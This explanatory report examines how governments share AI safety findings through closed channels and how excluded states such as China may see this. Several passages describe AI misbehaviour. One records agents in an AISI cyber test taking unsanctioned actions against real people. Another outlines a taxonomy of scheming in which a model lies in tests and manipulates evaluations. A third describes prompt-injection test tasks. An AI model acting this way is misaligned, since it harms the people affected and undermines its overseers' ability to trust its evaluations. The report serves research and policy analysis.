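# Allied-only sharing of AI safety information and how excluded states perceive it

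## What is allied-only sharing of AI safety information, and who takes part?

In allied-only sharing of AI safety information, governments pass what they learn about the risks of advanced AI systems to chosen partner states and withhold it from others, above all China. The practice dates from November 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a public body to test the most capable AI models. Several other governments have since set up similar bodies. The governments exchange methods and results through a ten-member international network and bilateral agreements. At least two of them have announced that they will also use their intelligence ties.

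In late summer 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, the most powerful model from the American developer OpenAI, shortly before its release, according to a government spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. After such a test, AISI can publish its findings for everyone, including readers in Beijing. It can also send a fuller account to a partner institute abroad. Britain and Canada announced in October 2026 that they would share sensitive material through a narrower route, the channels of the Five Eyes, which is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An official in Ottawa could therefore read in detail how testers got past a model's safeguards, while an official in Beijing has only the published summary.

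The last step of that example is hypothetical. The British government has confirmed the test, and the two governments have announced the route, but no government appears to have publicly identified a specific result that it shared with allies and withheld from China. Public knowledge of the practice comes from agreements, membership lists and official statements, and hardly any of it from documented transfers.

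### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk that governments adopted at a British summit in November 2023, ties the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the threshold rises as the technology improves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the passage at length. The signatories saw danger in deliberate misuse and in loss of control over a system, and they were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

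An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI for serious risks. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. It was called CAISI during most of the events relevant here. Araujo and colleagues compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that their work centred on evaluations, which test how a model behaves across tasks relevant to cyber, chemical or biological misuse. None of the three had regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates the European market.

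A safety finding is a result about what an AI model can do, how it fails or how someone can defeat its safeguards. Examples include a measurement of a model's skill at breaking into computer networks, a record of an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) straying outside its assigned task, and a working jailbreak (a way to get a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse).

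A closed channel shares safety findings only among chosen states. For any given channel, the states that receive the findings are included and the rest are excluded, so a country can be included in one channel and excluded from another. Japan, for example, belongs to the international network of institutes but not to the Five Eyes.

Three more terms help describe the effects of these channels. A confidence-building measure is a step short of a treaty that lowers the risk of misjudgement between states, such as advance notice of a military exercise or a telephone hotline between two capitals. Diplomats have mostly used these measures between rivals, so the term is an awkward fit for an arrangement open only to allies. Reassurance is a justified fall in one state's fear of what another intends or is hiding, so a government that relaxes because it was misled does not count as reassured. Suspicion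 is a rise in an excluded state's estimate of the chance that a channel serves to gain an advantage over it, whether or not that estimate is correct. The same channel can reassure the British government while making the Chinese government suspicious.

### Findings, model access and supply chains

A government that shares a safety finding gives the recipient a conclusion and perhaps some of the evidence, but not access to the model. When a developer grants access, an institute can run the model itself, often before release, and draw its own conclusions.

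Access to a model for testing is decided separately from the sharing of test results. Companies make the initial decisions about access, under voluntary agreements, while a government decides what to do with its own institute's findings. Anthropic, another American developer, released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro, relying on the *Financial Times*, reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI although it had given access to comparable American organisations. That decision did not prevent American officials from telling British colleagues what the American tests had shown. Equally, an institute with full access to a model may keep its results to itself.

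What an AI safety institute can share depends on which models it can test. CAISI announced in May 2026 that Microsoft, Google and xAI would let it examine new models before deployment, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safety guardrails. A state without such access, whether Kenya or China, cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, so it has to get the results from someone who has them or wait for the model's release.

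A third kind of cooperation is joint protection of supply chains, which concerns who controls the technology and the materials behind it. One example is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, in which the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to China-related risks, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The declaration is easy to confuse with the network of safety institutes, which began in the same city two years earlier.

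### Public reports

Publication is the widest channel for sharing safety information. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. The institute had run one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* appeared on 4 August with a full technical report attached. The finding was serious and unflattering to the institute, and it was available to China and Canada at the same time.

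The AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes results about Chinese models. Its website includes a summary of a comparison between the cyber skills of closed models and those of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

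The institutes have published only part of what they test. As of January 2026, AISI had published detailed evaluations of two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its results on safeguards covered 22 unnamed models, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Testers had made 1.8 million attempts to break those safeguards and had found a jailbreak for every model. A reader abroad could learn from this that no model was secure, but not which model was weakest or what had worked against it. AISI has published more since then, so these counts are out of date.

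Some governments want to make publication more regular. Governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a public directory of evaluation results in a call that the French presidency announced on 9 November 2026. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the directory would include only non-sensitive results and that the presidency gave no timetable. Even if the directory were complete, sensitive results would still be left to the closed channels.

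### The Network

The broadest closed channel is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). It launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union (through the European Commission), France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting, and the US institute became the Network's first chair.

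The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes made only modest promises to each other in their *Mission Statement* (2024), which covers four areas of work. They "plan" to share the most relevant research results and to develop common testing practices, which "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic tests. They also plan to work towards shared ways of interpreting tests, and to share information and technical tools with countries "in all regions of the world". All four plans are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member judges for itself what to share, and none can use the text to demand a particular result. The text also contains no rule of secrecy, so it doesn't stop Singapore, for example, from telling an outsider what it has learned in the Network. On this evidence, the Network is a closed channel because of its membership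 list rather than its rules.

The first joint exercise was correspondingly harmless. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already released for anyone to download. They tested general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about a text that the model has in front of it. The main lesson was that small differences in how two institutes set up a test can change the result. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, gives these details. When the Network launched, the United States explored multilingual testing with nine partners but assigned the most dangerous subjects to a purely American taskforce.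 The same fact sheet announced this taskforce, which brought in the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to test models in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber domains.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British and American officials describe the group's purpose differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress" and of unlocking the benefits of AI for everyone. Two months later, the American agency NIST gave an openly competitive reason for taking part. Its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science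 Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stated that CAISI participates to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also claimed that CAISI had founded the Network and promised that the centre would keep advocating for American interests there.

The Network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. There they completed their first guidance document, which advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping results comparable. The Canadian institute wrote a companion piece that favours openness but makes an exception for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators should withhold details such as test data on chemical or biological weapons and insights into jailbreaks. Both texts are public (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI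 measurement*, 2026), so states outside the Network can read much of what it is known to produce. The public record does not show whether members also exchange unpublished results on particular models, as the mission statement allows.

### Partnerships between pairs of governments

Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three priorities. The first is to work on common security standards. The second is to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The third is to improve the two governments' arrangements for sharing information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

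That last phrase is the clearest public sign that governments sort AI safety information by sensitivity and intend to share the sensitive part through intelligence ties. It is limited evidence, though, because the announcement states only an intention and neither defines "sensitive" nor gives an example. The subject of the exchange, "AI security challenges", could cover attacks by criminals or foreign spies as well as the behaviour of models under test. Staff exchanges could matter as much in practice, since a seconded evaluator sees how a result was reached, including failed attempts that never appear in a written summary.

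The relationship between Britain and the United States is older but has recently been less steady. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to carry out at least one joint safety test, and their institutes worked together in the Network's first exercise. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 followed in September 2026. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. According to those reports, the White House had asked the developers to withhold the models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

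By October, Narayan had announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models and working with the American government to assess their safety. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list every model under test, so it was unclear whether AISI had regained early access to everything that OpenAI and Anthropic produce. Ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan was "very confident" that testing would continue, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any such outcome could be.

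As of autumn 2026, the British–American arrangement consists of voluntary agreements between AISI and American companies, and cooperation between the two governments that the minister and the press describe only in outline. The dispute was about access to models, so it does not directly show whether the flow of findings between the two institutes also slowed. If the British institute had fewer models to test, though, it would have had less to offer in return.

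### Intelligence partners

The narrowest of the international channels runs between intelligence and security agencies. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a joint public statement on frontier AI. They expected it to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, sets out the five steps they recommended to organisations:

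- cut unnecessary access and external connections;
- install security patches faster;
- deal with outdated systems;
- tighten control over who can log in to sensitive ones;
- rehearse the response to a breach.

The statement followed an American order that suspended foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's most advanced models. The CNN report carried by Scripps News described the statement and the order as signs of growing unease among Western governments.

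A joint statement like this shows that the partners coordinate, since five agencies could hardly have agreed on a forecast, a set of priorities and a publication date without comparing their views. It does not show what information they exchange, and its advice would be as useful to a company in Shanghai as to one in Sydney. The agencies did anticipate that frontier models would "exceed current industry expectations", which suggests that they believed they knew something the industry did not. They may have had unpublished test results or intelligence about attackers, or they may equally have extended published trends a little further than most companies do. The statement fits either explanation, so a Chinese analyst would have had to guess which was right.

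### How allied are the allies?

"Allied-only" describes these groups loosely. Kenya and Singapore are founding members of the Network, but neither belongs to the Five Eyes or has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Norway and Turkey are in NATO but not in the Network. New Zealand is in the Five Eyes but not the Network, so neither group contains the other. India is also outside the Network. The members are better understood as partners whom the organisers chose for a mix of technical skill, regional balance and political trust, though no one has published how much each factor counted.

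Exclusion alone is therefore not a clear sign of hostility. Norway and India have little reason to infer from their absence from the Network that its members are working against them. China has more reason to wonder, partly because it builds advanced AI models and partly because it took part in the earlier diplomacy.

### China from Bletchley to the Network

China attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and signed the declaration, alongside the United States and Britain. By signing, it accepted the description of frontier risks quoted above, which stresses cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control. The British and American institutes date from the same month.

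The separation came at the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024, where China joined the general discussion of AI risk but not the group that planned to compare test results. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to build a network of institutes that would share research, including details of the models they had studied. *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests* (Landi, 2024) noted that China was not among them and had no representative at the virtual leaders' meeting where the agreement was made public. The British government confirmed that Chinese officials were taking part in the wider summit. The Chinese company Zhipu, which develops the GLM models that AISI later tested, signed safety commitments that day together with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

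The list changed a little before the launch in San Francisco six months later. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, did not appear as separate members, and Kenya joined. China was still not a member. The organisers invited scientists from non-member governments to the meeting, but the American fact sheet does not name those governments.

The Network links government institutes, and China had no clear equivalent in the autumn of 2024, but this may not explain its absence, because other founding members had no institute either. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with a body of the right type, and Australia, Kenya and South Korea were not among them. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, a year after it had joined. Araujo and colleagues also mention a Chinese AI Safety Network that brought together several organisations, but they found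 that it lacked strong links to the government and had announced no activities. China later set up a body of its own.

Members therefore did not need an existing institute to join. Neither the mission statement nor the fact sheet gives criteria for membership or mentions China. The most likely reason for China's absence is a political decision by the organisers, which the lack of an obvious Chinese counterpart would have made easier to defend. But the founding documents do not explain why China was not invited.

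The channels compare as follows, from the widest to the narrowest.

| Channel | Members | Known to pass | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Any reader, China included | AISI's account of agents acting outside their task; its comparison of open-weight and closed models; the Network's guidance for evaluators | How much detail the published versions leave out |
| The Network | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Testing methods; lessons from joint exercises | Whether members exchange unpublished results on particular models |
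| UK–Canada partnership | The two governments and their institutes | No specific finding; the governments have announced regular exchanges on capabilities and risks, and the use of Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting | What counts as sensitive; whether any such reporting has yet taken place |
| UK–US cooperation | The two governments and their institutes, with American companies supplying models | Methods from the exercise they led with Singapore; the British minister also reports joint work on assessing new models | Which findings each side gives the other; how secure British access to models is |
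| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | A common forecast and common advice on cyber risk, both public | The test results or intelligence, if any, behind the forecast |

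## Which findings are shared at each level, and why are some kept from rivals?

No government appears to have published its rules for deciding which safety findings go to which partners. Britain and Canada speak of "sensitive reporting" without defining it, and the Network's members share "as appropriate". The most detailed public answers are researchers' proposals for how the institutes should sort their findings. They are not official policy, but the little that is known about actual exchanges mostly fits them.

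### Thurnherr's three tiers

Lara Thurnherr, of King's College London, set out a procedure for deciding what the British and American institutes should pass to the rest of the Network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, singled out these two because they had more direct access to frontier developers than the other members. Her procedure starts with information that would do some good if shared. It might build trust between institutes, help the newer ones to do useful work, or bring them closer to agreement about risks. The institute then asks two questions:

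1. Is the information potentially proprietary, meaning that a developer could regard it as a trade secret?
2. If the information leaked, could it advance research on AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

The answer to each question can be no, unclear or yes. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network by default. If either answer is yes, the institute keeps the information out of the Network for now, but might still share it with a particular ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

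Thurnherr checked fourteen kinds of information for trade secrets and for details that would help an attacker. A definition of what counts as an AI incident, for example, passes both checks. The results of a test on an unreleased model fail the first, because they describe a product that competitors have not yet seen.

| Tier | Rule | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share with the Network by default | Lessons about running an institute; evaluation standards; risk management standards; testing software; definitions of AI incidents |
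| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Preliminary research; detailed evaluation methods; risk estimates and capability forecasts; results obtained before a model's release but shared after it; results obtained after release |
| "High Trust" | Keep out of the Network for now; at most share with particular trusted allies | Results shared before a model's release; access to unreleased models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; proprietary information such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |

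In this scheme, a test result moves from the top tier to the middle tier once the model is released, when the developer has less to lose from a leak. A full report of a break-in at an AI company could show thieves how to steal a model, but Thurnherr allows that institutes could share a less detailed version.

The Network's known work fits the bottom tier. Its first joint exercise used a model that anyone could download, and its guidance for evaluators is public. The British–Canadian plan to send sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes fits the top tier. Ordinary caution would produce much the same pattern, so the fit doesn't show that either government uses Thurnherr's framework.

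Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and that one evaluation result may be far more sensitive than another. She also warns that the British and American institutes might lose their advantage in access to information. The dispute over British access to Mythos 5.1 has since shown how the British institute could lose it.

Thurnherr's two questions have a further limitation that matters more for relations with China. They address the harm that could follow if information reached a competitor or a criminal, but not how an excluded state might react to being left out. She suggests that transparency could serve as a "confidence building measure", but she is referring to members of the Network. An official who followed the procedure would consider the risk of China learning too much but not the risk of China becoming suspicious, and so might underestimate the harm of withholding information.

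### Sorting findings by how close they are to danger

Thurnherr sorts findings mainly by the kind of information they contain. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, sort them by how close a model has come to a dangerous capability. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They wrote the paper because developers often disclosed what a model could do only when they released it, which left governments little time to prepare.

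Their "zoning taxonomy" breaks a dangerous capability down into precursory capabilities, which are simpler skills a model needs before it can acquire the dangerous one. They compare this to burglary. Someone who cannot handle tools cannot learn to pick locks, and someone who cannot pick locks will struggle to rob a vault. The taxonomy arranges these skills in zones that lead up to a red line, the point at which the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

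Pistillo and Stix give an illustrative list of zones for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of the people in charge of it. In the earliest zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can work out that people oversee it and that its goals differ from theirs. In a later zone, it can lie about its abilities during a test. Just before the red line, it can manipulate evaluations without anyone noticing. The approach would work only if developers and governments agreed on the zones, and in 2024 developers did not even agree on their thresholds for concern.

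As a finding moves towards the red line, the institute holding it would protect it more strictly. It could mark the finding as controlled, classify it, or restrict it to a short list of cleared people. Institutes would also warn each other whenever a model acquired a new precursory capability, provided the recipient could keep the information secure.

Thurnherr proposes keeping results on unreleased models out of the Network, while Pistillo and Stix want institutes to exchange warnings before release, when there is still time to act on them. But a warning need not include the evidence behind it. Intelligence agencies already write "tearlines", portions of a secret report that give its substance without revealing sources or methods. Pistillo and Stix suggest that institutes could likewise share only operative information, the part a recipient needs to act. For instance, the British institute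 could tell its Japanese counterpart that a forthcoming model can break into a common type of server and that operators should patch it. It would not have to name the model or explain how the testers got it to do so.

Pistillo and Stix also mention that, under a 2024 agreement, the British institute gave its American counterpart the results of its tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They cite Anthropic's announcement of the model, so the transfer must have happened by its release. Thurnherr would allow this kind of exchange only between trusted allies. AISI later published a detailed evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that may have included some of the results the Americans had seen early, so the transfer does not show that China was permanently denied the findings.

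Pistillo and Stix make adequate security, rather than alliance, the condition for receiving warnings, and they list China among the places with a body resembling a safety institute. But they would build on existing arrangements, namely the Five Eyes, NATO, and the EU's security agreements with Britain and the United States. A Chinese institute could have excellent security and still have no agreement under which an allied government could send it a classified warning.

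### Why governments withhold findings

Sharing some test methods would show people how to misuse a model. To learn whether a model could help with a cyberattack, evaluators have to draw out its full ability (elicitation). A detailed account of how they did this would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. A record of a successful jailbreak would help an attacker even more directly, since anyone who reads it can try the same thing. Thurnherr nevertheless puts detailed methods in the middle tier, because without them fewer institutes could run the tests.

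Results can also guide a competitor's research. If a test shows that a technique has given a model an unexpected skill, a rival laboratory learns which technique to try without repeating the failed experiments. Sharing only "safety" research does not easily prevent this because, as Thurnherr points out, work that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, and so more useful to whoever builds them. Pistillo and Stix add that news of a rival's progress could push developers to neglect safety in a rush to catch up.

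The third reason is that developers may stop cooperating. Araujo and colleagues found that the British and American institutes lack regulatory powers. The institutes therefore depend on companies' goodwill. A company whose secrets reached a competitor could refuse to hand over its next model, and an institute without models would soon have few findings to share. The EU's AI Office has a different problem, because companies may fear that it will use what they disclose against them. Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between the office's testers and its enforcement staff.

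These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Thurnherr does not cite a case in which a leaked evaluation helped a rival or a criminal. The September 2026 dispute shows that developers can refuse to give an institute access to their models, but the reported cause was a White House request, not a leak.

The reasons also differ in how much they have to do with China. The danger of misuse would justify keeping a jailbreak from almost everyone, and companies worry about commercial competitors in allied countries too. Only the concern about a rival state's research gives a government grounds to treat China differently from, say, Kenya. A refusal to share a finding with China may therefore have nothing to do with rivalry, but an outsider cannot tell which reason was decisive.

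### Originator control

A government that wants to brief China may not be free to do so. Under originator control, which intelligence agencies also call the third-party rule, a state that receives information needs the supplying state's consent to pass it on. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* cites a 1961 security agreement between Britain and the United States as a rare public example of the rule. According to Pistillo and Stix, the current agreement between Britain and the EU on classified information similarly bars each side from disclosing what the other has supplied without prior written approval.

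Suppose the American institute finds a way to defeat the safeguards of several models and sends the details to Canada as classified information. Canadian officials realise that the same method would probably work on a Chinese model and would like to warn Beijing, but they have to ask Washington first. If Washington refuses, they can stay silent or break the agreement and risk receiving less in future. If the report also contains British material, they need Britain's consent as well, so either country can veto the warning.

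Under the rule, a recipient can ask the supplier for permission to share material, and the supplier can give it in advance. For example, guidance from the American Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) allows agencies to share marked material with recipients the originator has already approved. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign disclosure of classified information*, an American agency may share another agency's secrets with a foreign government with that agency's consent, under a law, or at the direction of the President. An American president could therefore authorise a briefing for China that a Canadian prime minister could not authorise alone.

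Canada would still be free to share what its testers discovered independently. If the weakness also existed in an open-weight model, the testers could download that model, reproduce the finding and publish it. They could not do this with an unreleased American model they had no access to, so the state controlling access would also control who learned about the model's faults.

This rule applies to the narrower channels. The Network's mission statement contains no such provision, although a member could attach conditions to a particular result it supplies. Britain and Canada have not published the terms on which they will exchange sensitive AI reporting. Originator control will probably apply because they chose Five Eyes channels, but this is an inference from how those channels normally work.

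British law helps keep such exchanges out of public view. ICO's *Section 27*, guidance from the country's information regulator, describes an exemption from freedom-of-information requests for material obtained in confidence from another state. Officials must weigh the public interest before using it. In some circumstances they may also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold the information, so the absence of a public record is weak evidence that no transfer occurred.

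### Why keeping secrets can increase sharing

Without originator control, the supplier might not have shared the information at all, even though such control may look like an obstacle to cooperation. Political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson develop this argument for international organisations in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). They found that an organisation that can keep secrets may learn more and achieve more. Scholars, they explain, had long assumed that such organisations help states cooperate by spreading information.

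A state faces what Carnegie and Carson call a disclosure dilemma when it would gain from exposing another state's violation of an international rule, but publishing its evidence would allow others to adapt in ways that harm it. For instance, a satellite photograph of a hidden nuclear site may prompt other governments to move their own sites underground. When the likely harm is greater than the gain, the state stays silent. An organisation with secure storage, restricted access and penalties for leaks can ease the dilemma. The state gives the evidence only to the organisation, whose experts check it and announce their conclusion without revealing the details.

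One of their cases is the wars in the former Yugoslavia. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serb leaders learned what the surveillance had found and had the graves destroyed. The United States was reluctant to give the international war crimes tribunal intelligence for similar reasons. The tribunal then developed procedures to protect confidential material, and American officials began providing intelligence that helped it indict senior figures, including Slobodan Milošević.

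Carnegie and Carson also ran statistical tests on newly collected data, including one analysis of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they examined intelligence disclosures to the agency together with every known case of nuclear proliferation. They concluded that better protection of intelligence led states to share more of it and left fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The cause is harder to isolate, however, because the agency began accepting intelligence from its members in the early 1990s, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq. That discovery may by itself have made governments more willing to help.

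A drawback of this kind of secrecy is that a state with good intelligence can influence whom the organisation investigates by choosing what to disclose. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, gives the example of the United States, the IAEA's most prolific supplier of intelligence. As a result, the agency's scrutiny of Iran increased, while Pakistan, an American ally, received less attention.

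The argument supports closed channels for AI only in part. It gives a good reason to protect the details of a finding, since developers and governments will tell more to an institute that does not leak. But the IAEA and the tribunal used secret evidence to reach conclusions that they then announced publicly, and the IAEA's members include rivals such as China and the United States. A channel between allies protects the details but does not produce a public conclusion. Carnegie and Carson's evidence therefore shows the value of confidentiality but reveals little about the value of excluding particular states. Their theory also concerns violations of international rules, and a model's hacking ability does not violate any treaty.

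Their work also exposes a weakness in sharing only operative information. States sometimes lie, so a claim is harder to believe without its sensitive details. Canadian officials might accept a short British warning on trust, but Chinese officials would have more reason to wonder whether it was true and why they had received it. A tearline therefore works worst with the recipients for whom it removes the most detail.

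### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it too powerful for general release. Within a week, Britain's AI Security Institute had published its own tests of the model's hacking skills in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The report is fairly specific, and anyone can read it, including people in China.

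The institute used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other tests used cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to combine many steps into one attack. A range called "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

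The institute also published the model's failures and the limits of the test. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial control systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-defended organisation. The post ends with basic security advice, such as installing updates regularly, that would be equally useful to organisations in China and Britain.

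In Thurnherr's scheme, the advice and the general design of the tests belong in the bottom tier. The scores fall somewhere between her middle and top tiers, because Anthropic had announced the model but had not released it to the public. Her scheme would have the institute think carefully before sharing them even with the Network, but the institute published them. The level of detail probably made this possible, since a success rate does not tell anyone how to carry out an attack.

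The institute has not said what it left out, so the right-hand column below is an unconfirmed inference from the reasons for withholding given above.

| Subject | Published | Plausibly withheld (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated attacks | Number of steps, success rates and averages | Complete logs of successful runs, with the commands that the model used |
| The test method | Number of attempts, computing budgets and the general design of the range | The instructions and tools that drew out the model's best performance; tasks reserved for future tests |
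| Safeguards | Nothing | Results of any attempts to defeat them, and what worked |
| The model itself | Its name and how it compares with others | Technical details supplied by Anthropic; early results on later versions |

Logs and elicitation methods would help attackers most directly, so they are the most likely candidates for sharing through a channel such as the Five Eyes. Anthropic's technical details might not go to any foreign government, because commercial reasons alone put them in Thurnherr's top tier. No public source shows that the institute has passed any of this material to an ally.

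Insiders and outsiders also differ in when they learn the findings. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, states that the institute had early access to the model. If so, British officials probably knew the main results before the rest of the world and could have told their allies. That advantage may have been brief. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that in May the institute published tests of a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

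Even the published summary included a finding that readers could use. The model did better the more computing it used, up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion from this result that defenders must spend more on finding weaknesses than attackers spend on exploiting them. An attacker could conclude from the same result that they need to outspend the defenders.

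However, the public evidence did not settle how dangerous the model was. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later gathered everything it could find for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. A Chinese analyst would have had to work from the same public material, without access to the model or to anyone who had tested it.

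## Do the channels reassure the states inside them?

Evidence from 2024 to 2026 only partly supports the assumption that closed channels relieve suspicion among the states inside them. One common objection to these channels, that they cause as much suspicion outside as they relieve inside, relies on that assumption.

Allies have milder fears about each other than rivals do. Britain does not expect an American attack, but it could still be surprised by an American model that can break into its hospitals' computers, or by an American decision about who may use that model. Early warning would make such surprises rarer. A shared view of risk would also help, because governments that measure a danger the same way can more easily agree on when to worry. It is hardest to assure partners that the state hosting the developers is not hiding a danger, because partners that cannot test the models have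 to take the host's word.

No member government appears to have said publicly that the channels lowered its fears in any of these ways. The evidence comes from what members have done together and how they reacted when Washington acted alone.

### The Network's joint tests

By July 2025 the Network's members had run three joint testing exercises, their best-documented work together. The first, in November 2024, tested Llama 3.1. In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led a study of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

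The same nine members ran the largest exercise, on AI agents, and published an account of it in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the main results. The United States is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise.

Singapore led the part of the agent exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The institutes took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others gave it an innocent job, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third type, the agent could easily make a harmful mistake, such as posting a list of tweets without noticing that one included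 a password.

The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Mandarin Chinese, although no Chinese institute took part. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Human reviewers who knew the languages then checked those judgments.

The agents passed only about 40% of the English tasks and did slightly worse overall in the other languages. The better agent's highest score in any language was about 57%, whereas top scores had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation rather than action. The judge models also disagreed with the human reviewers in 23% to 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages. UK AISI cautions that the dataset was small and that the two exercises differed in models and topics.

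In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU testers ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They began with identical settings, and each institute then varied some of them. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. But the agents had run into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have made the models look less capable than they were.

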